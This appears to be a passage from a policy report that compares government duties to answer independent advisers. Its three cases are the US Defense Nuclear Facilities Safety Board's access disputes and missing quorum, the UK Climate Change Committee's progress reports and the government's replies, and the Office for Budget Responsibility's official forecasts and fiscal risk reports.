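The Secretary's acceptance of a recommendation did not ensure that the work was finished. By law, the department must complete an implementation plan within a year or explain the delay. In July 2026, almost five years after the Secretary's acceptance, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that the department still owed the Board work promised under the plan.

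The department rejected another recommendation, 2019-2, outright. It concerned the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The board then used its power to impose reporting requirements, and in October 2023 asked for a yearly report on safety improvements there. It could therefore keep seeking information after the rejection, at least until the department missed the report due in April 2026.

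### Order 140.1 and the fight over access

A safety board needs to know what is happening at the sites to make useful recommendations. In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which, as Defense Daily reported, sharply limited the board's access to the department's contractors. It also removed less hazardous facilities from the board's oversight. The board's technical staff believed these included the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, according to ProPublica's *Nuclear Safety Board Slams Energy Department Plan to Weaken Oversight* (2018). An official replied that board members would still have some access to the less hazardous facilities.

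At a hearing that August, department officials called the changes benign and refused to pause them. Joyce Connery, a board member, pointed to ageing buildings, a changing workforce and pressure to raise production. "This seems to be the perfect storm for accidents to happen," she said (Insurance Journal, 2018).

In December 2019 Congress sided with the board, replacing its right of "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access", whatever hazard category the Secretary had assigned to a facility. Under the amended law, the Secretary can refuse access only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their work. The board must report denials to Congress every six months. The Government Accountability Office later found that the department had wrongly claimed in the order the right to decide what access was appropriate.

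Congress then told the board and the department to agree on how to work together, and they signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022. The department refused no access requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to Exchange Monitor. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) again reported no denials.

### The dispute returns in 2026

In its next report to Congress, from January 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) still listed no formal denials but complained of delayed responses. On 10 March two senior department officials told site managers not to give the board draft safety standards or information about internal deliberations. Staff who thought a request might fall outside the board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters.

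The officials argued that Congress had created an adviser with limited jurisdiction. Its remit covers only defence nuclear facilities and excludes the safety of atomic weapons. They also said the department had to keep advice to the President and the Secretary confidential.

In a letter of 29 April, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied that the law entitles it to whatever access "the Board considers necessary". The law excludes atomic weapons from the board's remit, but the next sentence gives the board any weapons information it needs for its other work. The 2019 amendment also forbids the board to disclose "deliberative process information", a rule that would make little sense if the board had no right to receive such information. The board has the stronger case on these points. The department has a stronger case when it says that some buildings at a weapons site are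 outside the board's remit, but that does not settle who decides which information about those buildings bears on nuclear safety.

By July the board had counted eight explicit denials in six months, and it described its difficulties with access as "the most significant in its history". It also treated long-overdue requests as denials in practice, because the department could withhold information by not replying. At the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, the board's staff had asked for 33 documents to review the safety of electrical testers, because stray current could enter a nuclear explosive. On 11 March the department paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction, and the board could not carry it out.

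Department officials justified the eight denials by saying that meetings were for the department's own people, that documents were "pre-decisional" or internal, or that they covered matters outside the board's mission. They did not claim in any of the eight cases that the material was classified. The law deals fairly well with military secrets, but it has been less effective when an organisation simply wants to keep outsiders away from its drafts and meetings.

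The dispute was still unresolved in late November, despite the publicity. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported that the board was still having difficulties at the Nevada nuclear site, where it had sought unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and access to operational databases.

### A board with one member

The board also has a shortage of members. The U.S. Code provides for five, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. Three make a quorum. The board lost its quorum on 31 January 2025, when Connery retired as chair, and has had only one member, Patricia Lee, since that October, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). The problem predates the current administration, and Malone, in *Nuclear weapons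 safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*, blamed both Trump and Biden.

Since 2022, the law has let the chair make recommendations without a quorum for up to a year, but only if another member agrees. Lee is the only member, and the year ended in January 2026. The board therefore cannot issue new recommendations, although the Secretary is still required by law to answer them.

The staff can still inspect sites. Before leaving, the previous acting chair also delegated to senior officials the power to impose reporting requirements. But some Energy Department officials cited the missing quorum as a reason not to answer the board. The board rejected this argument in its April letter, saying the department's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum.

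The President must also respond by a deadline. When a member's term expires, the President has 180 days to nominate a successor or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and must then report every 90 days until making a nomination. The law sets no penalty for failing to do so. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association was still criticising the White House for nominating too few people. Lee's term ends in October 2027, and the reappointment rules seem to bar her from a second term because the Senate confirmed her less than two years into the first.

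## 2008–2025: The Climate Change Committee and the duty to reply

The American nuclear safety board has broad powers but only one remaining member. Britain's Climate Change Committee cannot issue subpoenas or station inspectors, but it reports every year, and the government has answered each of its progress reports since 2019. Its record is a better guide to what a duty to reply can do when the advisory body is functioning.

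### A law that almost nobody opposed

In the early 2000s the British government was on course to miss its target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by a fifth by 2010, and missing it would have had no legal consequences. In 2005 Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, began campaigning for a law that would bind ministers to regular cuts, and David Cameron's Conservatives, then in opposition, took up the idea. The Labour government published a draft bill in 2007. The House of Commons passed the final version in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3, and it became law on 26 November.

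The bill that created the Committee originally aimed to cut emissions by at least 60 percent between 1990 and 2050. Before the Committee legally existed, a shadow version of it advised ministers to aim for 80 percent, and they changed the bill. In 2019, again on the Committee's advice, Parliament raised the target to net zero, under which Britain would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits.

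Most of the ministers who have had to answer the Committee belonged to parties that voted for the Act, so the first decade was a fairly easy test of the design. A harder test has begun now that some politicians have pledged to repeal the Act.

### The Committee's position in law

According to a UK Government memorandum on the Act, the Committee advises the British government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on how to reduce emissions, and on any other climate question they raise. Within it, a separate Adaptation Committee deals with preparations for floods, heatwaves and other effects of a warmer climate.

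The four governments appoint the members jointly, which makes it harder for any one government to fill the Committee with allies. The Committee has about eight members. In the early years most were economists, financiers and physical scientists, according to Averchenkova, and the members' expertise now includes energy engineering, research on climate and health, and behavioural science. The yearly budget is about £6 million to £7 million.

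The Act protects the Committee's right to publish better than it protects its funding or its access to information. The Committee has sometimes interpreted its mandate broadly. For example, the Act does not require it to consult the public, but in its advice on the sixth carbon budget it used the recommendations of a citizens' assembly that six Commons committees had commissioned.

### From advice to a carbon budget

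"Comply or explain" covers the level of each carbon budget, and the seventh, for 2038 to 2042, shows how the rule works in practice.

In 2025 the Committee recommended a limit of 535 million tonnes of greenhouse gases for the five years from 2038 to 2042. That is an average of 107 million tonnes a year, compared with 407 million tonnes in 2025. The law gave ministers until June 2026 to set the budget, about twelve years before it begins, so that businesses and later governments would have time to prepare. In their October 2025 response to the Committee's progress report, ministers said only that they would consider the advice.

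Ministers proposed the recommended level the following year. The House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee, a group of MPs that monitors environmental policy, questioned the responsible minister and endorsed the proposal. Westminster Brief's *Climate Change* (2026) reports that the minister then told the Commons the budget would cut emissions by about 87 percent from 1990 levels. Parliament voted the budget into law, according to Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026). The government must now publish a plan for meeting it as soon as reasonably practicable.

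The *Climate Change Act 2008* applies a similar rule to changes in the 2050 target. Averchenkova reports that governments accepted the recommended level for each of the first six carbon budgets. The government also accepted it for the seventh.

This is an impressive record, although a carbon budget, like any distant target, is easy for a minister to accept. The Committee also has to judge what the country can manage, and it may avoid recommending a budget that no government would accept.

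Ministers can also accept the Committee's number but not its advice on how to meet it. The Committee wanted Britain to meet the seventh budget without buying credits for emissions cuts made abroad. The government's plan for the sixth budget already relies on such credits for international flights, and the Committee has warned that the credits may be scarce or of poor quality.

### The progress report and what a reply must contain

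The yearly progress report deals with the present government's policies, so it is more likely to cause trouble. In the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), staff take the cuts that the government expects from each policy and judge how likely they are to happen. A plan counts as credible if it has funding, a timetable and the necessary supporting measures. The lowest rating applies where plans are missing, unfunded or clearly inadequate.

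Britain has promised other countries that it will cut emissions to 68 percent below their 1990 level by 2030. The Committee found credible plans for 44 percent of the reductions still needed, plans with some risks for another 15 percent, and no plan for 17 percent. The government says it is committed to the 68 percent target, but its published policies would achieve a cut of 65 percent by 2030.

The Committee then makes recommendations, and the minister must respond. Section 37 of the Act, headed *Response to Committee's reports on progress*, has six short subsections. It requires "a response to the points raised" by each report, after the minister has consulted the devolved governments on a draft. The first response was due by 15 January 2010.

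Unlike the US law on accident recommendations, the section does not require the minister to accept or reject each recommendation, set a timetable or give reasons for a refusal. A British minister can satisfy the Act's wording by describing existing policy in the same general area.

### Five recommendations from the 2025 round

In June 2025 the Committee made 43 recommendations to the UK government and 52 to the devolved governments. Ministers published their answers on 29 October, according to the UK Government's *Committee on Climate Change 2025 progress report* (2025). The UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) begins with achievements and a summary of ten priority actions, followed by a long table that lists every recommendation with an answer. In June 2026 the Committee graded what had happened since, so readers can follow individual recommendations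 through a full year.

One recommendation was for a long-term, funded programme to replace fossil fuel heating in schools, hospitals and other public buildings. In its summary, the government pointed to £255 million for solar panels on about 250 schools, 260 health service sites and 15 military sites, and said existing grants for cleaner public buildings would continue until 2027/28. But in the table, about 65 pages later, it said there would be "no additional allocation of capital funding" in the current spending period. Officials were looking into private finance instead. The following June, the Committee reported "no progress". It expected the private finance schemes to pay for solar panels and energy efficiency but not for new heating.

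The Committee also wanted ministers to bring back a planned rule that all heating systems installed after 2035 must be low-carbon. The government refused, writing that "placing restrictions on consumers is not the focus of this government's efforts". Yet it accepted the aim, ending the same reply by saying that low-carbon systems should make up the vast majority of installations from 2035, "in line with the CCC's recommendation". The Committee again recorded no progress.

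The top priority was to make electricity cheaper by removing environmental levies and other policy costs from bills. The government promised to set out its plans "in due course". Ministers rarely reveal tax and spending decisions before a budget, so this reply may have been less evasive than it looked. The budget that autumn removed some of the costs, which the Committee judged "some but insufficient progress". Electricity still became more expensive relative to gas between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, because changes in other costs more than offset the cuts.

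The phrase "in due course" appears throughout the table, on subjects from hydrogen heating to charging points for lorries. Action sometimes follows. The government also used the phrase for a Land Use Framework, a plan for balancing farming, nature, housing and energy across England, then published the framework within months, and the Committee recorded good progress. But ministers had started consulting on it in January 2025, five months before the Committee recommended it, so they might well have published it without the recommendation.

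Ministers took longer to act on the recommendation about aviation and shipping. In 2022 the Committee asked them to complete the legislation that would count Britain's share of international flights and shipping in its carbon budgets. The UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) Annual Progress Report 2022 recommendations* (2023) promised to legislate "at the earliest opportunity, subject to Parliamentary scheduling". In October 2025 the government answered the same request by promising to do so "at a convenient opportunity", again subject to scheduling. It brought the regulations to Parliament in 2026. The change was mostly bookkeeping, since ministers had set the sixth carbon budget in 2021 at a level that already included these emissions. The yearly replies did not make ministers hurry, but they left a dated record of the promise, which the Committee could keep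 raising.

### The grades for all the recommendations

The Committee found good progress on eight of the 43 recommendations to the UK government, moderate progress on 13, insufficient progress on 17 and no progress on four. It thought it was too early to judge the remaining one.

The grades have some of the same weaknesses as the NTSB's closure rates, because the Committee marks the government against the Committee's own recommendations. The Committee says it welcomes different policies that would cut emissions by as much, but that in many areas the government had proposed no alternative.

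Results in the devolved nations varied even more. The Committee recorded good or moderate progress on 12 of 16 recommendations in Wales, 10 of 18 in Scotland, where five more were too early to judge, and only 4 of 18 in Northern Ireland. All three governments had replied in the same document in October 2025. The Scottish Government must also reply to a separate report on Scotland under a 2009 Scottish law (Scottish Government, 2026). The wide gap in results suggests that a government's willingness and capacity to act matter much more than whether it has to reply, although the recommendations differed and some were no doubt harder than others.

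### Late replies and the orders that allowed them

The 15 October deadline has proved easy to move. The table shows the replies since 2019 whose timing is clear.

| Committee's report | Reply due | Reply published |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 15 October 2019 | 15 October 2019 |
| June 2022 | 15 October 2022, extended by order | 30 March 2023 |
| June 2023 | 31 October 2023, after an extension by order | 26 October 2023 |
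| July 2024 | 19 December 2024, after an extension by order | December 2024 |
| June 2025 | 15 October 2025, extended by order | 29 October 2025 |

The UK government also answered the 2020 and 2021 reports. Officials list its responses in *Government responses to the Committee on Climate Change (CCC) annual progress reports* (2016), which they keep up to date.

Ministers extended the deadline every year from 2022 to 2025. The UK Parliament's *Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period) Order* (2022), dated September 2022, allowed the longest delay. The government's reply then came out 166 days after the normal deadline and 90 days before the next progress report, which left the government very little time to carry out its promises before the Committee assessed it again.

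The 2023 extension was shorter and had a more practical explanation. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report* (2023) notes that the deadline fell while Parliament was away for the party conferences, from 19 September to 16 October. Officials also had 300 recommendations to answer. Two years later the Committee made only 43 to the UK government, which presumably made replying easier, though the reply was still two weeks late. NQA's *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2024) notes that the 2024 order, made by the new government that had taken office in July, moved the deadline by about two months.

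Parliament's power to strike down an extension has had little practical effect. Ministers made the 2025 order on 3 September. A House of Lords committee considered it and made no comment. On 22 October the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which checks whether ministers' orders are legally sound, drew it to the attention of both Houses. The government's reply had already been public for a week when the formal procedure ended on 5 November, the date given in the UK Parliament's *Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period) Order* (2025).

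Ministers need an order to move the deadline, so they must at least announce a delay in advance and name a new date. But they can move it every year, which makes it more like a default than a limit. A fixed date a few weeks after the conference break might produce more punctual replies.

### What the High Court enforced

Campaigners have used the courts to enforce other parts of the Act, with more dramatic results. Section 13 requires the minister to prepare policies that will enable the country to meet its carbon budgets, and section 14 requires the minister to report them to Parliament.

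Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged the government's Net Zero Strategy of October 2021. Officials had calculated that the policies they could measure would deliver about 95 percent of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget. But the minister who approved the strategy had not seen how much each policy was supposed to contribute. In July 2022 Mr Justice Holgate ruled that the minister had lacked information he needed to comply with section 13. He also ruled that the strategy told Parliament too little to satisfy section 14, and ordered a new report by the end of March 2023. He rejected the argument that the measured cuts had to add up to 100 percent, because a minister could rely partly on judgement.

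The government responded to the court's demand for better information with a Carbon Budget Delivery Plan that contained over 3,000 pages of new detail, according to Modern Power Systems' *Greater transparency no substitute for real delivery*. The detail showed more clearly how far behind the policies were, and the Committee said that its confidence in the targets from 2030 onwards had fallen markedly in a year.

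The same groups went back to court and won again. In May 2024 Mr Justice Sheldon found that the minister had assumed every policy would deliver its full savings, without enough information about the risk that individual policies would fall short. This breached section 13, but the challenge under section 14 failed this time. The government had to write another plan, which it published in October 2025.

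In both cases, the judges examined what the minister had known when approving a plan and, in the first case, what Parliament had been told. Courts can decide such questions without judging whether a climate policy is good. Neither judgment enforced the reply duty or ordered ministers to adopt any of the Committee's recommendations. The reply duty in section 37 gives courts less to rule on. A court could probably order a minister to produce a missing reply, but it would be reluctant to rule that a reply was too vague.

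The judgments may still have affected when the government replied. It published both replacement plans on the same days as its late replies to the Committee, 30 March 2023 and 29 October 2025. Publishing them together made sense, because the government could give a fuller reply about future policy once the policy was ready. The shared dates also suggest that the plans, and the court orders behind them, influenced the timing more than the section 37 deadline did.

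### Denmark, France and Ireland

Other European countries have attached different duties to similar councils. France has a plain duty to reply, like Britain's, but with a longer deadline. Its government must answer the recommendations of the High Council on Climate, whose 13 independent experts report on the country's progress, within six months.

Ireland relies more on "comply or explain". Its Climate Change Advisory Council proposes carbon budgets, and the government must give reasons if it departs from them. Averchenkova credits the council with influencing changes to the carbon tax and the end of subsidies for peat and coal. Part of her evidence is a 2020 evaluation, from a year before Ireland rewrote its climate law and enlarged the council. The council therefore seems to have had some influence even under the weaker law.

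Denmark's duty to act goes furthest. In 2026 the Committee found that the British government's plan falls short of the 2030 target, and under section 37 the minister only has to respond to that finding. If Britain had Denmark's rule, a finding like this would put pressure on the minister to present extra policies to Parliament.

Averchenkova concludes that duties to respond and to act make advisory bodies more effective. Her comparison supports this only loosely, because the bodies also differ in staffing and a parliament willing to pass a strong duty may already take climate change more seriously. She adds that Spain and Slovenia have passed laws requiring similar replies, although their councils had not started work by August 2026.

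### Studies of the Committee's influence

*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (2021), by Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan, combined an analysis of parliamentary debates with interviews and found that politicians from different parties used the Committee as a trusted source of information. Their earlier assessment of the Act's first ten years credited the Committee with improving political debate about climate change.

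This is good evidence that politicians pay attention to the Committee, but it does not establish that they made different decisions as a result. An opposition MP who already wants faster emissions cuts will quote the Committee because its findings support that position, and a minister will quote it when it praises the government. Interviews can reveal more about why a decision was made, but people who helped to create or run the system have some interest in believing that it works.

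In *Advising national climate policy makers* (2022), Dudley, Jordan and Lorenzoni followed the Committee's advice over a longer period. Such a study can show how an adviser changes its approach as governments and problems change, and its findings are less likely to be skewed by one unusually good or bad year. But it is still hard to tell how much the advice influenced policy, as the Land Use Framework illustrates. When the government adopts a policy the Committee recommended, the advice may have caused the decision, or the Committee may have endorsed something officials were already preparing. The Committee may also have softened its advice in the hope that ministers would accept it.

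To measure the Committee's effect, researchers would need to know what Britain would have done without it, and no close equivalent exists for comparison. Emissions had fallen to half their 1990 level by 2025, and the country met its first three carbon budgets, but these results don't show how much the Committee contributed. Almost half of the fall since 2008 came from electricity supply, where coal disappeared and renewable power grew. The Committee had pressed for cleaner electricity, but cheaper wind turbines, carbon prices and European pollution rules also encouraged the change.

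The studies also look at the Committee as a whole, so they cannot isolate the effect of section 37. The Committee would still publish reports, brief MPs and appear in the newspapers if the government did not have to respond.

### Whether the reply is an empty form

Critics have complained for years that the replies contain little. On the day the 2019 reply came out, the Committee's chief executive, Chris Stark, said the government had "a plan for a plan" (Committee on Climate Change, 2019). Ministers' ideas included a new cabinet sub-committee, according to the renewable energy association REA. The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) found more detail in the strategy that accompanied the March 2023 reply, but thought the strategy largely restated existing policy.

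Some answers in that reply avoid the question. For example, the Committee had asked the government to keep a promise to legislate for better energy efficiency in privately rented homes. The government answered that it had held a consultation and would publish a summary of the responses, but it did not say whether it would legislate.

Ministers can also count their responses in a flattering way. In its October 2023 reply, the government claimed to be "partly or fully acting" on 85 percent of the Committee's priority recommendations, mostly through existing commitments, according to edie's *Government rubbishes CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*, but "partly" could cover almost anything. The Committee's own grades for the 2025 recommendations, under a different government, were much less generous. Bob Ward, a policy director at the London School of Economics, wrote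 to the government about its approach to net zero, and the energy minister, Stuart (2024), replied that publishing the October response had fulfilled the government's duty under the Act. He was right about the law, and critics worry that publishing a reply is enough to meet the duty.

But the same reply also shows how the duty can be useful, because it gave critics a clear position to argue against. The Committee had criticised the expansion of fossil fuel production, and the UK Government's *Responding to the Climate Change Committee's (CCC) 2023 Annual Progress Report* (2023) stated that "this government will not ban new oil and gas in the North Sea". It defended the decision by citing jobs, imports and energy security.

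The government makes its most valuable admissions in the item-by-item table, including that it has no new money for public buildings and has rejected the 2035 heating rule. It would probably have left both out if it could have chosen its own subjects. The responsible department has to write something about each recommendation, and readers can tell even from an evasive entry that the department has no firm answer.

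On this evidence, the duty to reply is fairly good at making governments disclose their positions and poor at making them change policy. Much of its value depends on the Committee checking each promise a year later. Without the 2026 grades, the government's answer on public buildings would have looked like a modest programme in progress. Section 37 does not require this follow-up, and an adviser with fewer staff might not be able to do it for 43 recommendations, let alone 300.

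Parliament could also make more use of the replies. The Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026) records its September 2026 hearing with Emma Pinchbeck, the Climate Change Committee's chief executive, on that year's progress report. The hearing took place five weeks before the government's reply was normally due. MPs could hold a second hearing after the reply and question the minister about the table of answers, without any change to the Act.

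## 2010–2021: The Office for Budget Responsibility and the official forecast

The OBR has more immediate influence than the Climate Change Committee because the budget uses its forecast and, on the same day, it publishes its view of whether the Chancellor's plans meet the government's own fiscal rules. Ministers can take months to answer the Committee and then promise to act later. However, the rule that makes the OBR's forecast official is in a document the Treasury writes, not in the act that created the OBR.

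### Why the Treasury gave up the forecast

Before 2010 the Treasury produced the official forecasts and the Chancellor signed them off. The forecasts were consistently too optimistic, according to *Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a think tank. The Independent's *An office to calibrate degrees of uncertainty* reported the Treasury's own figures for the budgets from 2000 to 2009. Forecasts for one year ahead underestimated the deficit by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP, and forecasts for five years ahead by an average of 3.5 percent, or £52 billion in the prices of the time.

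Some of this was bad luck. The worst errors came during international upheavals such as the 2008 financial crisis, which outside forecasters also missed, and in Labour's early years borrowing had sometimes been lower than forecast. But the Treasury also had fiscal rules to meet, and critics suspected officials of adjusting forecasts to produce the results ministers wanted, as Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) recall in *The OBR*, a paper from the Resolution Foundation think tank.

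The Conservatives promised an independent forecaster in their 2010 manifesto. They entered government, in coalition, just after a year in which the deficit reached 9.9 percent of GDP, the highest since the Second World War. It was a convenient time to give up control of the official forecast, because lenders needed reassurance and the embarrassing forecasts on record had all been made by the previous government. The OBR published its first forecast in June 2010, and Parliament established it in statute the following March.

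### The 2011 Act

The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires the OBR to forecast the economy and the public finances at least twice a year. It must also check the accuracy of its old forecasts every year and analyse whether the public finances are sustainable. It has "complete discretion" over how it does this work, except that it must take the government's policies into account and may not consider the effects of alternatives. If a Chancellor raises income tax, for example, the OBR can estimate the revenue, but it can't publish an estimate of what a higher sales tax would have raised. The CBO, by contrast, has to discuss alternative ways of dividing money among programmes. The British restriction keeps the OBR out of arguments between parties but makes it less useful to the opposition.

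The chair and two other senior members form the Budget Responsibility Committee, which is responsible for the forecasts. They serve five-year terms, and nobody can serve more than two. The Chancellor can dismiss them only on listed grounds, which include long absence, bankruptcy, misconduct and being "otherwise unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job. That last ground could be read broadly, so the Treasury Committee's veto over dismissals probably protects them more than the list does. At least two non-executive members, whom the OBR nominates, review its work, but the veto does not cover their dismissal. The Treasury Committee most recently used its power over appointments in July 2026, when it confirmed the economist Jonathan Haskel as chair, according to the OBR's *Autumn 2026 forecast date announced* (2026).

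The Act gives the OBR's funding much weaker protection. The Treasury may pay the OBR whatever it "considers appropriate", on conditions of its choosing, and the commitment to fund it three years ahead is only in the Charter. Curtice and colleagues point out that the OBR has to negotiate its budget within the Treasury's allocation. The department whose plans the OBR judges therefore decides how many people the OBR can hire. The OBR has about 50 permanent staff. Belgium's planning bureau, which also produces official forecasts, has twice as many, and the Dutch equivalent has about three times as many.

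The right to government information has two limits. Other laws that restrict disclosure override it. The US Congress removed this exception for the CBO in 2024. The OBR also has to know that the information exists. *Chart of the week OBR forecast evaluation*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, reports that the Treasury did not tell the OBR about some items it knew of before the March 2024 forecast. To prevent a repeat, the current Charter requires the Treasury to volunteer all relevant information about pressures on departmental budgets before each forecast and at regular intervals in between. HM Treasury's January 2017 version had no such clause.

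The OBR must explain the main assumptions behind every report it makes under its main duty. It must also publish each report and lay it before Parliament, so ministers can't suppress it, but the Chancellor chooses the forecast dates.

The last of the six features is what the government must do with the analysis. This part of the Act does not require the government to use the forecasts or respond to the reports.

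### What the Charter adds

Those duties come from the Charter for Budget Responsibility, which the Treasury drafts and which takes effect once the House of Commons approves it. The Act forbids the Treasury to use the Charter to prescribe the OBR's forecasting methods, and requires 28 days' notice of any change to the OBR's guidance.

HM Treasury says the government uses the OBR's forecasts "as the official forecasts" for its budget but "retains the right to disagree", in which case it must explain why to Parliament. Its wording was the same in 2017. A Chancellor who used this right would have to argue in public that the independent forecaster was wrong while asking investors to lend on the basis of a more optimistic forecast. It was easier not to commission a forecast. A Chancellor did this in 2022, and Parliament amended the Act in 2024 to close that gap.

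Abolishing the OBR would take a new act, but a government with a majority could drop the adoption rule with a single Commons vote. It would not have to give the 28 days' notice, because the rule is not part of the guidance to the OBR.

For the OBR's first five years, the government had no duty to respond formally to its warnings about long-run dangers. In October 2015 Parliament approved a revised Charter that required a report on fiscal risks at least every two years and a government response within a year, according to the OBR's *Fiscal risk report* (2017). The government still did not have to respond to the OBR's separate report with long-term projections. In January 2022 Parliament gave the OBR more freedom over the content of these reports, and the OBR has since combined them into one yearly report, which the Treasury must now answer within a year.

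That deadline is generous. The Treasury responded to the September 2024 report in June 2025, according to the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025), and the OBR published its next report a month later. This left readers little time to see whether the government was acting on the earlier report before the new one came out.

### The answer to 57 risks

The OBR's first risk report, published on 13 July 2017, listed 57 threats to the public finances. They ranged from recessions and banking crises to the government's habits, such as failing to raise fuel duty in line with inflation. The report also tested what would happen if several struck together.

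The Treasury replied on 17 July 2018, four days late. HM Treasury's *Managing fiscal risks* (2018) runs to well over 100 pages and ends with a register that names the ministry or agency responsible for each of the 57 risks. This is more than the Charter requires, and it makes it harder for a department to claim that a problem is someone else's responsibility.

The Treasury made a real concession on inflation. Britain borrows unusually heavily through index-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so higher inflation quickly raises the government's interest bill. The Treasury reported that it had cut sales of these bonds in its latest borrowing plan and would review how many to sell in future. When inflation surged in 2022, the cost of index-linked debt helped push borrowing above the OBR's forecasts.

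On government guarantees, the Treasury took credit for a system it had introduced in 2016, a year before the OBR's report. This system for approving new guarantees and similar promises had covered more than 60 commitments worth £158 billion by the time the Treasury described it.

The OBR warned that the "triple lock", a promise to raise the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 percent, would make pensions steadily more expensive. The Treasury noted the warning but kept the policy for the rest of that Parliament, replying that it had helped bring pensioner poverty to historic lows. When a government rejects advice, a duty to respond can secure little more than a clear refusal with a reason, as the Treasury gave here.

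The OBR had warned that health spending was one of the largest long-term pressures, but a month before the reply the Prime Minister promised the health service in England over £20 billion a year more by 2023–24. The Treasury said that taxpayers would have to contribute "a bit more" and left the details for later. The OBR's *Overview July 2019 Fiscal risks report* (2019) said that the extra spending might be "just the first down-payment".

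The Resolution Foundation said the report "spurred a flurry of activity within the Treasury". That seems right, and the Treasury's reply is more substantial than most of the government's answers to the Climate Change Committee. This may be partly because the Treasury also controls public spending.

The next reply was much narrower. The OBR published a second risk report in July 2019, and by the time an answer was due, Britain was in a pandemic. In *OBR 2020 Fiscal Sustainability Report and response to OBR 2019 Fiscal Risks Report* (2020), a written statement to Parliament that July, HM Treasury understandably chose to focus on the risks from Covid-19. The pandemic also showed that a list of known risks can miss the most important one, since neither of the OBR's two charts of major risks in 2017 had included a pandemic.

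### How a forecast shapes a budget

The process starts when the Chancellor names a date. On 31 July 2026, the OBR announced that it would publish its next forecast on 28 October, about three months later.

OBR staff first forecast the economy, then the tax revenue and spending that would follow from it under existing policy. They depend heavily on officials in other bodies, including the tax authority and the benefits department, and share many economic models with the Treasury. The three committee members challenge the results, ask for changes and send successive versions to the Chancellor. In one round that the OBR described, the Chancellor received a fiscal forecast on 1 February and a revised economic forecast five days later, which became the basis for another fiscal forecast.

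The Chancellor meanwhile decides on new measures. Unlike in the American system, the government itself calculates what each measure will cost. The OBR examines the calculation and states publicly whether it agrees, disagrees, or had too little time or information to judge.

An invented example shows how these steps constrain a Chancellor. Suppose a fiscal rule requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending in a target year, and an early forecast shows a surplus of £12 billion. Weak wage figures then reduce the forecast surplus to £7 billion. The Chancellor wants a tax break for small firms, which officials expect to cost £6 billion. The OBR thinks more firms will claim it, and after some argument the officials raise their estimate to £9 billion, so the plan misses the target by £2 billion.

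The Chancellor can shrink the tax break, find the money elsewhere, or keep the plan and miss the target. No law prevents the Chancellor from missing it, but the OBR will report the failure on budget day, in a document that journalists and bond traders read immediately. Most of the pressure therefore comes before publication, while the Chancellor can still change the plan.

Finally, the OBR adds the budget's wider effects. For example, higher public spending can raise demand and so bring in some extra tax. The CBO's conventional estimates leave out these effects. The OBR then publishes its forecast along with its judgement on the fiscal rules. Under the 2017 Charter, it had to judge whether the government's policy gave "a greater than 50% chance" of meeting the main target. A tiny difference in the central forecast could decide the result, as it could with the CBO's estimates and the Senate's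 spending limits. In October 2026 the OBR (2026) judged that the government would meet its main target, but by a margin that was "small relative to risks around the forecast".

The OBR still forecasts twice a year but now has to assess whether the government is meeting its fiscal rules only once a year, at the budget. According to HM Treasury's *Draft Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the government made this change to give businesses more certainty, following a recommendation from the IMF. The OBR also no longer has to issue a formal verdict on the rules alongside a bad spring forecast.

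### The forecasting record

In 2023 the OBR reviewed its first 27 forecasts and compared them with the Treasury's from the previous 20 years. A Treasury minister said in a written answer that the review had found the OBR about as accurate as outside forecasters, and that its forecasts of GDP and borrowing had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's.

The Treasury had already made a similar claim in *Managing fiscal risks*. Using IMF data up to 2015, it found that the average error in borrowing forecasts for the year ahead had fallen by more than a third since 2010. But the earlier period included the financial crisis and the later one was fairly calm, so part of the improvement was luck. Conway, in *OBR*, complained that the OBR's first forecast of growth for the year ahead was off by 1.4 percentage points, compared with an average error of 1.3 for the Treasury since 1990, but a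 single forecast made in the aftermath of a crisis is very weak evidence of the OBR's accuracy.

The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2023), however, acknowledges a tendency to overestimate growth and underestimate borrowing. The Treasury used to err in the same direction. The table compares the Treasury's averages with some of the OBR's individual forecasts.

| Forecast of borrowing | Years ahead | Amount by which borrowing exceeded the forecast |
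|---|---|---|
| Treasury average, budgets of 2000–2009 | 1 | 0.4% of GDP |
| Treasury average, budgets of 2000–2009 | 5 | 3.5% of GDP (£52 billion) |
| OBR, June 2010, for 2014–15 | 5 | £60 billion |
| OBR, March 2021, for 2022–23 | 2 | 0.8% of GDP (£21.5 billion) |
| OBR, March 2022, for 2022–23 | 1 | 1.2% of GDP (£29.3 billion) |
| OBR, March 2023, for 2024–25 | 2 | 2.0% of GDP (£66 billion) |
| OBR, March 2024, for 2024–25 | 1 | 2.0% of GDP (£65 billion) |

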